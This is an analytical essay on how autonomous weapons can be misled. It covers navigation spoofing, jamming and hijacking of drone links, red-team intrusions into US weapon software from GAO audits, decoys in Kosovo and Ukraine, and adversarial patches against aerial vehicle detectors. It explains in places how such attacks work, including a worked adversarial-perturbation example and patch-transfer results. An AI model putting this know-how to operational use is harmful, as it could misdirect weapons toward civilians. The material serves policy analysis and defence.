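### A false position and a weapon that searches

A false position makes a weapon aimed at fixed coordinates miss, which endangers whatever is at the point it hits instead. If the weapon searches for its own target, a false position moves the whole search area, so the software, though working correctly, looks for targets in a place that nobody checked.

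Suppose a commander makes sure that a square ten kilometres on each side contains no civilian lorries, then sends a drone to search it for military ones. A spoofer shifts the drone's position by four kilometres along one side, so 40 of the 100 square kilometres it searches lie outside the square. If that outside area has one civilian lorry per square kilometre, the drone can come across forty of them, and its software may not be able to tell them from military lorries. A Shahed that came down at random in the same area would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of landing within 30 metres of a lorry.

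The danger depends on the weapon's target profile. A Harpy diverted over a town without military radars would find nothing to attack, but over its owner's air defences it might find many radars to attack.

Autonomy also helps a drone correct small navigation errors. A drone that can recognise a launcher from 500 metres away can still hit it after a navigation error of 200 metres, while one aimed at coordinates would miss. But target recognition makes large errors more dangerous. These conclusions rest on how such weapons work, because there seems to be no documented case of an army spoofing an autonomous weapon into attacking the wrong objects.

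### What a radio link gives and costs

With a working radio link, a person can approve a target, redirect the drone or call off the attack, but an enemy may also be able to send commands over that link. A Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign "Secret" said in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that his unit had sent Russian drones false commands while posing as their operators. One command disconnected a drone from its controller, and the drone failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. This is one officer's account, but unlike the Predator case, it describes real interference with control. A drone that checks a secret code on every command is much harder to hijack, although an enemy can still jam its radio link.

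Jamming the operator's link prevents a semi-autonomous drone from attacking, because a person must first approve the target. A supervised autonomous drone attacks unless a person stops it, so jamming can make it fully autonomous by leaving no one able to intervene.

Designers must also decide what a drone does when it loses its radio link, and the cautious choice is easy to exploit. Some Russian drones turned back to the last place they had a good signal. Secret's unit switched its jammer on and off to make such a drone fly back and forth until it ran out of fuel. An army that keeps losing drones this way has a strong reason to let them continue without a link and, if they can recognise targets, choose one themselves.

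| Control and navigation | Can the owner call it off? | What an enemy can do by radio |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link to an operator | Yes, while the link works | Jam the link, or send false commands if the drone accepts them |
| Fibre-optic cable to an operator | Yes, unless the cable breaks | Nothing to the link |
| Satellite navigation, no link | No | Jam or falsify its position |
| Inertial sensors and terrain images, no link | No | Very little |

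Nobody could have used radio to hijack the drones without antennas that attacked Zaporizhzhia, but their operators couldn't have recalled them either. An enemy may still be able to fool the camera of a drone that has no radio link, or plant malicious code in the drone before launch.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Russian drones carry Kometa antennas to resist interference with satellite navigation. Each antenna combines the signals from several small elements so that those arriving from some directions cancel out. Satellites are overhead and most jammers are near the horizon, so the antenna can weaken a jammer's signal while still receiving the satellites. But it can suppress signals from only a limited number of directions at once, and the share of Shaheds that Ukraine reports as diverted suggests that the protection is far from complete. Ukraine's military intelligence service found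 37 foreign-made components in Kometa modules and says that sanctions have made them harder for Russia to get.

Fibre-optic cables defeat jamming near the front, but they are no use for a Shahed that flies hundreds of kilometres. Russia has turned to terrain images for those flights. Its Susanin system matches what the drone sees with stored pictures, much as Ukraine's mid-range drones do. Jamming cannot affect Susanin, but bad weather, poor visibility, changes in the landscape or poor stored pictures can make it less accurate. Russia has been collecting the pictures with its own drones during attacks. Beskrestnov said in December 2026 that Susanin was in use but still very inaccurate.

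Armies can also look for a link that is harder to jam. Ukrainian and Russian pilots have moved their video to higher frequencies, some of which Secret's equipment can neither detect nor block. From January 2026 Russia fitted Starlink satellite terminals to many of its drones, which let operators steer them over much longer distances, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. SpaceX cut off this use in February.

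Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet. It had about 46 working satellites in early December 2026 and needs 220 to 250 for full coverage, which will take at least eleven more launches at sixteen satellites each. Until then, Russian operators can use it only when enough satellites are overhead. Each launch lengthens the time in which they could watch a drone's video over Ukraine and choose its target themselves. Beskrestnov thinks Ukraine has a few months to find a way to jam the network.

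## The Pentagon's failed security tests: intrusion into weapon software

Jamming and false navigation signals affect what a weapon receives by radio but don't change its software. Someone who breaks into the software can read the weapon's data, shut it down or change what it does. Armed forces rarely admit that this has happened to them, so the best public evidence comes from tests in which the Pentagon had its own teams break into American weapons. The fullest account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

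### Two people and one day

GAO reviewed test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons, mostly ones still under development. Test teams acting as the enemy tried to break into a weapon's software, then watched whether its operators noticed the intrusion and could recover from it. In nearly every major weapon tested this way in those years, the teams found a flaw serious enough to endanger the weapon's mission.

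In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, saw what they were seeing, and disrupted the system to find out how the operators would react. A third made a message appear on the users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people who could get physically close to it, as a visitor touring a warship can.

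Weak passwords were a common problem. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several programmes had installed commercial software without changing the default password. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time it takes to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying. A capable state can do that, but a password that can be guessed in nine seconds also lets in people with little skill or patience.

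Some of the flaws were already known. One team found that the developers had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws in an earlier test report, and the team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor's error. Another team got in through ten flaws that earlier tests had identified. These failures are harder to excuse than a quick break-in, because the Pentagon had already paid for the tests that found the flaws.

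Operators often didn't notice the intruders. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately making "noise". When a team restarted a system to interrupt its mission, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. In another test, the warning software detected the team, but its indicator was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

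These findings matter for supervised autonomous weapons because a supervisor must notice that something is wrong before they can stop the weapon. Even noticing may not be enough. In one test, operators saw the intrusion and tried to block it, but the test team easily got around them. In another, operators needed outside help to restore the system.

### What stayed secret, and what the tests could not show

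GAO did not name the weapons. It kept some examples deliberately vague, let the Pentagon review the text before publication, and promised Congress a classified briefing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Patriot, Aegis or any other weapon with an automatic mode was among those that failed. It is also unclear how much "full control" covered. The published examples concern terminals, data and passwords, and none involves a team firing a weapon or changing its target.

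Some programme officials thought the tests were too harsh, because the teams had more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, replied that this made up for the far greater time and money a real enemy would have. Their reply is persuasive for attacks by large states. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Another team could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon depended on it. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low or moderate ability.

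The tests probably missed many flaws, but the reports may also make the weapons look worse than they were in service, because developers could still correct a flaw before the first unit received the weapon. The results also largely reflected policies from before 2014, when the Pentagon began a more serious effort to secure its weapons.

Many officials, including some whose systems had never been tested, told GAO that their systems were secure. They pointed to the protections they had installed, but the test teams had repeatedly defeated protections of the same kind. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes the auditors' judgement that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" whose designers had not adequately considered cyber security.

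### Since 2018

The Pentagon's own testers largely agreed with the auditors. DOT&E, the office that oversees weapons testing under realistic conditions, reported for fiscal 2018 that tests were still finding flaws that could defeat a mission. It also reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio critically disrupted missions in fiscal 2023.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives somewhat better figures. It rated twelve systems on survivability, meaning their ability to withstand enemy action, and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. It gave cyber weaknesses as the main reason for the poor ratings. In the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated 40 of 132 systems as survivable, or 30 per cent.

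Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If the underlying rate were still 30 per cent, chance alone would produce six or more good ratings out of twelve about one time in eight. The ratings also cover missiles, electronic warfare and other dangers, so they don't show how much cyber security alone has improved. Some of the old limits on testing remain. DOT&E still lists networks and subsystems that its cyber testers may not touch, and the results for the F-22 fighter, among others, are classified.

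The office also has fewer people to look for flaws. GAO reported in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of its weapons oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining staff each oversee more programmes, often outside their field. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* quotes GAO's warning that weapons may reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but adds that GAO had not confirmed any such case. If future reports list fewer flaws, it will be hard to know whether weapons have improved or testers have had less time to examine them.

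### Intrusions outside the tests

In 2011 malicious software turned up on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. Wired, which broke the story, reported that the software was recording the crews' keystrokes. The Air Force said that it was a common password-stealing program, that it had infected only support computers separate from the flight controls, and that pilots had not lost control of any drone. If that account is right, the infection is evidence that the support computers were poorly protected, but not that an outsider could steer a drone.

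Other intruders have sought information. In 2018 a hacker stole US Air Force files about an armed drone, and the files later leaked onto the dark web, according to ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities*. In July 2025 Ukrainian hackers working with military intelligence claimed to have copied the files of Gaskar, a Russian drone maker, and erased its servers. Stolen designs and captured weapons can help an enemy find flaws. Ukrainian specialists, for example, could read the unencrypted code of the captured Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia.

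An intruder may also be able to reach a weapon through its suppliers. Also in July 2025, the Russian developers of modified software for Chinese commercial drones reported an intrusion into the servers that distribute it, though they said the software was safe. If an intruder altered an update, every drone that installed it would carry the alteration. DOT&E recommends security checks of suppliers and of the facilities that produce military software. An enemy could also tamper with a weapon before it reaches its users by supplying counterfeit parts, which the tests in GAO's audit did not cover.

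Keeping a weapon off every network makes intrusion harder but doesn't rule it out. Scharre illustrates this with Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that spread on removable drives and could therefore reach industrial computers with no internet connection. Its target was probably Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It sabotaged the machinery while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Similarly, an intruder couldn't reach a drone without a radio link during its flight, but someone still has to load its maps, targets and software beforehand.

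None of these cases shows anyone hacking an autonomous weapon into attacking the wrong target. The test teams broke into weapons with the Pentagon's permission, and the other incidents involved support computers, stolen files, a software distributor and an industrial plant. Scharre treats such an attack as a possibility, not as something that has already happened. He also cautions that it is hard to be certain that something has never happened in cyberspace, and an army whose weapon had attacked the wrong people would have good reason to keep the cause secret.

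### One flaw in many weapons

Scharre argues that hacking an autonomous weapon could have much worse consequences than hacking other weapons, because the enemy could direct its attacks and nobody would be there to stop them. He doesn't claim that autonomous weapons are easier to hack. He makes a similar argument about accidents. The danger depends on how much damage a weapon can do before a person next has a chance to intervene, and an army usually has many copies of a weapon, all with the same flaw.

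His civilian example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that started using new software in 2012. The program did not register that its trades were complete, so it kept repeating them. It had no off switch, and engineers took 45 minutes to stop it. By then it had made four million trades and lost $460 million, more than the firm's entire assets of $365 million. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so the firm could have survived if someone had been able to stop the program after one minute.

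The argument can be put as a product:

wrong attacks = *r* × *t* × *n*

Here *r* is the number of wrong attacks per hour by each affected weapon, *t* is the number of hours until people regain control, and *n* is the number of weapons affected. Suppose ten armed drones share a flaw that makes each of them attack the wrong object twice an hour, and people need three hours to regain control. The drones will make 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 wrong attacks. The numbers in this example and in the table are invented and serve only to show how the result changes:

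| Arrangement | Wrong attacks per hour, each | Hours until control | Weapons affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can intervene for three hours | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| A supervisor stops the drones after six minutes | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| A person must approve each attack and rejects nine wrong targets in ten | 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Nobody can intervene, but each drone has only four missiles | 2, until the missiles run out | 3 | 10 | 40 |
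| Nobody can intervene, but only half the drones have the flawed software | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |

The supervisor does better than the person who approves each attack only because the table is based on the supervisor noticing the problem within six minutes and having a working link to every drone. If the supervisor takes three hours to notice, as could easily have happened in some of the tests GAO reviewed, the total is back to 60.

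Autonomy has little effect on how many weapons a flaw affects, since ordinary homing missiles of the same type also share their software and its flaws. It does affect the other two factors. A pilot who sees one missile go astray can hold the next, while autonomous drones already in the air go on attacking. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, the Army could change the settings of every Patriot battery within days because people still controlled them, though this did not prevent Lieutenant White's death.

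### What limits the damage

Scharre acknowledges that a weapon's range, endurance, sensors and ammunition limit what it can do. The limit on ammunition is especially strict for drones that blow themselves up, such as the Harpy. Each Harpy can attack only once, so a hundred flawed Harpies can make at most a hundred wrong attacks, however long people take to regain control.

For such weapons, the number of launches before anyone notices the flaw matters more than the length of each flight. An army that launches five drones an hour and needs six hours to find the flaw will have sent 30. If it launches one a day, it may have time to investigate the first wrong attack before launching another drone. Launching slowly helps only if someone finds out what the drone hit, which is difficult without a video link, as in the reported test near Chasiv Yar.

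Using several versions of the software also reduces the damage, but seemingly different versions may share components. Russia's V2U and Molniya drones both use the Jetson Orin computer, so a flaw in the software that comes with it could affect both. GAO notes that many American weapons likewise rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. More versions also mean more software to test and repair, which is a drawback for organisations that had trouble correcting known flaws.

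An intruder may also find it much easier to disable a weapon than to redirect it. In some of the tests in GAO's report, merely scanning a system caused parts of it to shut down. To make a drone attack the wrong vehicles, an intruder would have to change its target profile or search area while leaving everything else working. A weapon that fails to fire can still get people killed, as happened aboard the Stark, but it doesn't attack the wrong target. However, an intruder who does gain control can choose when to act, and would presumably wait until many drones were in the air, whereas an accidental flaw may appear while only one is flying.

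### Why human approval is not always a safeguard

Semi-autonomous weapons are vulnerable to the same kind of intrusion. The team that took over operators' terminals could manipulate the system the operators were using. An intruder with that much access might be able to show an officer a rocket launcher while sending the missile the coordinates of a house. The officer would then approve the attack even after a careful check, because the display would show the wrong target.

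A target-recommendation system could spread one false entry even more widely, since many officers may work from the same data. In another invented example, an intruder alters a target database, and ten officers each approve six wrong targets an hour. In three hours they would approve 180 attacks, three times as many as the ten drones would make without anyone's approval. Nobody is known to have done this to Lavender or Maven, but the Minab strike shows that a mistaken database entry can get past every reviewer.

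The Minab case also weakens Scharre's contrast between human and machine mistakes. He argues that people's mistakes tend to be individual, and quotes Hawley, who reviewed the Patriot incidents, as saying that another person in the same position might have decided differently. That is often true, but people who share the same training or data can make the same mistake, as the reviewers at Minab did. A person adds a separate check only if they have information that did not come through the compromised system.

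Still, shared mistakes are a greater danger with software than with people, even if the software makes fewer mistakes on average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 100 crews has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a wrong attack on a given day. There will be one wrong attack a day on average, and more than five on only about one day in 2,000. Now suppose 100 autonomous weapons share a flaw that makes them all attack wrongly on one day in 200. The average is only half a wrong attack a day, but on the day the flaw appears there will be 100. Scharre therefore calls it a red herring to ask only whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person. He goes too far, because the average matters to the people who would die in ordinary mistakes, but an armed force must also decide whether it could accept the worst day.

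### Software that finds flaws

Computers can also search for the flaws. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for programs that could find weaknesses in software without human help and repair or exploit them. More than a hundred teams entered, Scharre reports, and seven programs competed in the final on a closed network. Mayhem won. Its developer, David Brumley, compared its ability to that of a competent security specialist just out of college. Such tools have improved greatly since then, and the Pentagon has worked on one called CADAVER, which DOT&E describes as a program for using AI to find flaws in complex software. Brumley said that attack and defence used the same technology, but he and the contest's manager, Mike Walker, expected defenders to gain more because they can examine their code before anyone else has it. Defenders will gain much less if they repair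 only one flaw in twenty, because an enemy who captures a copy of the weapon can use the same kind of tool to search for the other nineteen.

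## Dummy vehicles and altered images: deceiving target recognition

A weapon can attack the wrong thing even if nobody has tampered with its software or radio links. It attacks whatever matches its target profile, so an enemy can deceive it by changing what its sensor picks up. The noise-makers that Allied ships towed in 1943 misled German torpedoes in this way, and wooden rocket launchers have similarly misled Russian forces in Ukraine. Deception can hide a real target, draw fire onto civilians, or make an army waste a weapon on a dummy.

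### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for eleven weeks to drive them out of Kosovo, and the Yugoslav army set out dummy tanks and guns. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* quotes a former NATO commander as saying that the alliance hit many of them. The best count comes from a NATO team of 35 experts, who visited 429 locations that July. The Independent reported what NATO concluded about 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

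| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit supported by several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Without the duplicates there were 162 strikes, so at least 6 per cent hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43 per cent. The true figure is probably well below that, because the unconfirmed strikes must also include misses and strikes that damaged vehicles the Yugoslavs then towed away.

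Estimates of Yugoslav tank losses differ even more. The Pentagon's tentative figure in June 1999 was 120 tanks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*). A British minister later told Parliament that NATO had physical evidence of 14 (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 May 2000 vol 350 c612W*). A Yugoslav general admitted to losing seven (The Independent, *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*). Both sides had reasons to distort their numbers, but decoys also made it harder for the attackers to count destroyed tanks. An attacker that mistakes dummies for tanks wastes bombs and overestimates how much of the enemy's force it has destroyed.

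The dummies in Kosovo deceived pilots rather than software. According to a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO used 956 munitions against tanks, only 40 of them guided. One NATO pilot, writing for NDU Press (2019), saw the number of decoys grow during the war, which suggests the Yugoslav army thought they were working.

### Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine

In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine was building wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher mounted on a lorry. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*. An anonymous senior Ukrainian official said the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibrs in a few weeks. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) puts the price of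 a Kalibr at $6.5 million, so ten would cost $65 million.

The figure rests on that one official. Ukraine's General Staff told Ukrainska Pravda that the subject was too sensitive for public discussion, according to *Destroy me quickly* (2024). There is some indirect support. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones* reports that Russia claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent, while the Pentagon said all 16 were still operational. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said in an article that ran in the Press Herald that hits on decoys may have inflated the Russian claims. Ordinary exaggeration could also have inflated them.

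Decoys have since become common. One volunteer team sent about 200 dummy launchers for Stugna anti-tank missiles to the front. The number that drew fire is not public.

The wooden launchers apparently deceived people, since a Kalibr flies to coordinates that someone has given it. Software that searches for a launcher's shape could make the same mistake. Ukraine says its mid-range drones also compare engine heat to avoid dummies, but a decoy builder can add a heater.

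A decoy wastes less of the attacker's money when it draws cheap drones instead of missiles. Ten small attack drones at $1,700 each cost $17,000, far less than ten Kalibr missiles. The decoy may still be worth building if it keeps those drones away from a real launcher.

### Marines under a cardboard box

Scharre's later book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial in which US Marines got past a robot's detector with almost no equipment. The trial was part of Squad X, a DARPA programme meant to improve a squad's awareness of its surroundings, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. For six days, engineers used a team of Marines to improve the system's ability to detect people. The Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, Business Insider reports, and eight of them tried to get close enough to touch it without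 being detected.

HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that Marines easily beat a DARPA robot's recognition system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another approached disguised in fir branches. The system had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed all of them, though a human guard would have noticed a moving tree.

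The story comes from one man, called Phil in the book's account, and the published excerpts don't include how often the system detected people who approached normally. The Marines also had six days to get to know the system. An enemy could learn similarly by noting which of its vehicles the drones attack and which they ignore. Engineers could add pictures of cardboard boxes to the training data, but that would not prepare the system for other disguises.

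### Why a small change can flip the answer

The Marines changed their appearance completely, but an adversarial example, an input altered to make a machine-learning system misclassify it, may look almost the same as the original. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits the computer scientist Christian Szegedy and his colleagues with first showing that changes invisible to people could make a program give a wrong label with high confidence.

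The usual explanation is that a picture contains a great many pixels, and tiny changes to all of them can add up. Imagine a very simple program that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

Here *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is the weight the program learned for it. The program outputs "lorry" if the score is above zero. Suppose a picture has 40,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the score is +0.3. An attacker who knows the weights makes each pixel with a positive weight darker by 0.01 and each pixel with a negative weight brighter by 0.01, a change a person would hardly notice. The score falls by 40,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.4, to −0.1, and the program no longer outputs "lorry".

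Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.002. This is why a little camera noise seldom flips the answer, although a calculated change of the same size can. Real image-recognition models are far more complicated than a single sum, but for very small changes they often behave much like one.

### From pixels to paint

Altering every pixel is a digital attack, which requires access to the picture inside the computer. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an enemy who had broken into the network could probably do more damage in other ways. A physical attack changes fewer pixels, but changes them much more, by putting something into the scene, such as a printed pattern on a roof or new paint on the whole vehicle.

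A physical pattern faces limits that a digital one does not. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) notes that a printer can reproduce only some colours, the pattern has to fit on a flat part of the vehicle, and a camera high above it loses the fine detail. One pattern must also work on different vehicles and from different positions. In the paper's simulations, a pattern calculated for a single picture made the software stop recognising 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patterned area. When the same pattern was used for all the vehicles, this fell to 6.5 per cent.

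The attacker's knowledge also matters. With a copy of the model, an attacker can calculate which changes will lower its score. Without one, he has to design a pattern against some other model and hope that it transfers. Shrestha and colleagues tried both approaches in simulation on two models of similar design. The table shows how many more vehicles each pattern defeated than an ordinary marking of the same size, in percentage points:

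| Model under attack | Pattern designed for this model | Pattern designed for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| Swin-T | 5.6 | 3.2 |

Knowing the model roughly doubled the effect, though each pattern comes from a single run. An enemy can learn which model a weapon uses if the model is publicly available, or by capturing a weapon with readable code, as Ukraine did in Zaporizhzhia. The weapon's owner can then retrain the model, and the enemy has to hope the old pattern still works on the new version.

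### Patterns on real vehicles

Two teams filmed full-size vehicles outdoors with printed patterns and got opposite results. Du and colleagues put patterns on the roofs of three cars, or laid patterned strips around the cars, and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone. They had full knowledge of the detector, and its average score for a car fell by 25 to 80 per cent according to their table, although their text gives the upper figure as 85 per cent.

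Lowering a car's detection score does not always hide the car. With a cut-off of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 is still detected if its score falls by 25 per cent, to about 0.68, but not if it falls by 80 per cent, to 0.18. Outdoors, roof patterns worked better than strips on the ground, although the strips had done better in one of the digital tests.

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, tested patterns meant to deceive models that detect vehicles. Adding such a pattern digitally to test pictures cut one model's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The model still found most of the real vehicles but also reported many that did not exist. The team then put printed patterns 1.2 metres square on the roof of a Jeep and on the ground, and filmed the Jeep from a drone as it drove around a desert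 property in California. They found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap:

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the camera | 40 and 60 metres | Mostly about 120 metres |
| Pictures used to design the patterns | From the same street and car park | From other places |
| Allowance for changes in size | Yes | For one pattern only |
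| Effect outdoors | Scores fell by 25 to 80 per cent | None in any frame |

Size seems especially important. At the scale of the satellite pictures used to design it, one of the desert patterns would have been 48 metres wide, 40 times the width of the printed version. In one digital example, shrinking a pattern by about 10 per cent cancelled its effect. The test by Hartnett and colleagues shows that a pattern fails if its designers do not match its size to what the camera will see. It does not support their broader conclusion that such patterns do not seriously threaten current aerial detectors. The test by Du and colleagues was unusually favourable to the attacker, who knew both the detector and the place.

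### What the newer tests add

Recent work has not settled the disagreement. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports digital tests in which calculated patterns cut a detector's accuracy from 56 per cent to between 6 and 11 per cent. Random patterns cut it to between 20 and 40 per cent, so part of the effect came from putting anything at all on or around the car. The paper's outdoor results match those of Du and colleagues in every row of the table, and the caption cites Du and colleagues' paper, so they are not independent evidence, although Shrestha and colleagues count them as such.

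Shrestha and colleagues printed their own pattern and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances equivalent to the heights in their simulation. The pattern did not fool the detector in any of the 21 usable pairs of photographs. A pattern that worked 13 per cent of the time would still fail all 21 times in about one experiment in 20, so the true rate could still be that high. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

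Their simulations suggest that the pattern works much less well from farther away. Against one model, it succeeded in 69 per cent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. At 500 metres, a two-metre pattern would be only about four pixels wide in the picture from the drone camera described earlier. It could hardly affect a drone's choice of target at that range, though it might still disturb recognition as the drone came closer.

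Covering the whole vehicle gives the attacker more surface to alter. In the simulations of *ALLUDE* (2026), a texture for an entire car reduced a detector's accuracy to zero in all nine weather conditions. But neither that texture nor any of the published ones completely evaded detection when the camera moved, as it does on a diving drone.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate in a physical test. The test used only a few pictures of 18-centimetre model vehicles with camouflage projected onto them, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on full-size vehicles outdoors.

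### Defences

One defence is to train the detector on altered pictures with the correct labels, which works best against the kinds of pattern the trainers thought of. Many earlier patterns were conspicuous or used colours that are hard to produce in real cloth, so *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes patterns in ordinary camouflage colours, partly to help developers make their detectors harder to fool. A person would notice a garish pattern on a lorry, but only if they saw the picture before the attack.

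Other software looks for suspicious patches and blurs or removes them. Woo and Lee cite research showing that even when a program locates a patch well, the detector may still fail to find the vehicle. They also suggest comparing successive video frames, since a lorry that vanishes for half a second is suspicious. A second type of sensor can also help, because a pattern that confuses a camera doesn't necessarily change an engine's heat. But each added check may also reject real targets, and every extra sensor makes a cheap drone more expensive.

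DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. The earlier one, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), did not give armed forces a reliable way to check the systems they already use. In its description of the later one, SABER, DARPA writes that the ability to test deployed military AI for such weaknesses is still limited, and that the risks "remain largely unknown". It adds that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

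SABER is meant to build a model team of attackers, much like the teams that broke into the Pentagon's weapons, and equip it to test AI on the battlefield. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that the least explored danger is an enemy who combines several kinds of attack. For example, an enemy might jam a drone's link so that the operator cannot see that its target is a dummy. SABER does not appear to have published any test results yet.

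### Wrong targets without an enemy's help

Even a detector that nobody is trying to deceive can select mostly wrong targets if real ones are rare. Suppose an area contains 5 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The detector recognises 90 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for tanks. If it examines every vehicle once, it will select on average:

5 × 0.90 = 4.5 tanks

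1,000 × 0.01 = 10 civilian vehicles

The share of wrong selections is then:

10 ÷ (10 + 4.5) ≈ 69 per cent

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the detector finds nine out of ten tanks and is right about 99 out of 100 civilian vehicles. But a drone that attacked the first vehicle its software selected would hit a civilian one more than two-thirds of the time.

Finding every tank would barely help, because 67 per cent of the detector's selections would still be wrong. To bring the share of wrong selections below 10 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1 in 2,000. A commander could do better by choosing an area with fewer civilian vehicles. If there were only 20 alongside the 5 tanks, the same detector would select an average of 0.2 civilian vehicles, and about 4 per cent of its selections would be wrong.

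The calculation treats each vehicle as a single independent test, but a drone captures the same vehicle in many frames. That gives the software more chances to make a mistake, or to correct one if it waits for several matching frames. A person who checks each selection could also remove many of the ten, if the picture is clear and there is time to look.

### How deception changes the numbers

The first row of the next table repeats the example above, and each other row adds one change. The numbers are invented. "Camouflage" here means anything that makes a tank harder for the software to recognise.

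| Situation | Tanks selected | Dummies selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Wrong selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 69% |
| 20 dummies, of which the detector accepts 80 per cent | 4.5 | 16 | 10 | 85% |
| Camouflage halves the detection of tanks | 2.25 | 0 | 10 | 82% |
| The attacker lowers the cut-off in response, so that the detector finds 80 per cent of the tanks but has 3 per cent false alarms | 4 | 0 | 30 | 88% |
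| An enemy marks 50 civilian vehicles so that the detector accepts half of them | 4.5 | 0 | 34.5 | 88% |

The dummies add 16 wasted attacks but do not put any more civilian vehicles on the list. If the attacker has only ten drones and assigns them at random to targets on the list, the dummies protect civilians. Without dummies, about seven drones would hit civilian vehicles and three would hit tanks. With them, about five would hit dummies, three would hit civilian vehicles and one or two would hit tanks. If the attacker keeps sending drones until everything on the list has been hit, the dummies do not protect civilians.

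Camouflage adds civilian vehicles to the list only indirectly, by giving the attacker a reason to lower the cut-off. In the example, lowering it triples the number of civilian vehicles selected. An army that hides its tanks can therefore put civilians in greater danger without directing fire at them.

There is good wartime evidence for only some of these methods. Dummies drew NATO bombs in Kosovo and reportedly Russian missiles in Ukraine, though people chose those targets. Armies have long hidden their vehicles from people. The plastic sheeting over Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks is meant to hide them from software, but nobody has published evidence of whether it works. Patterns calculated to fool recognition software have hidden cars only in experiments.

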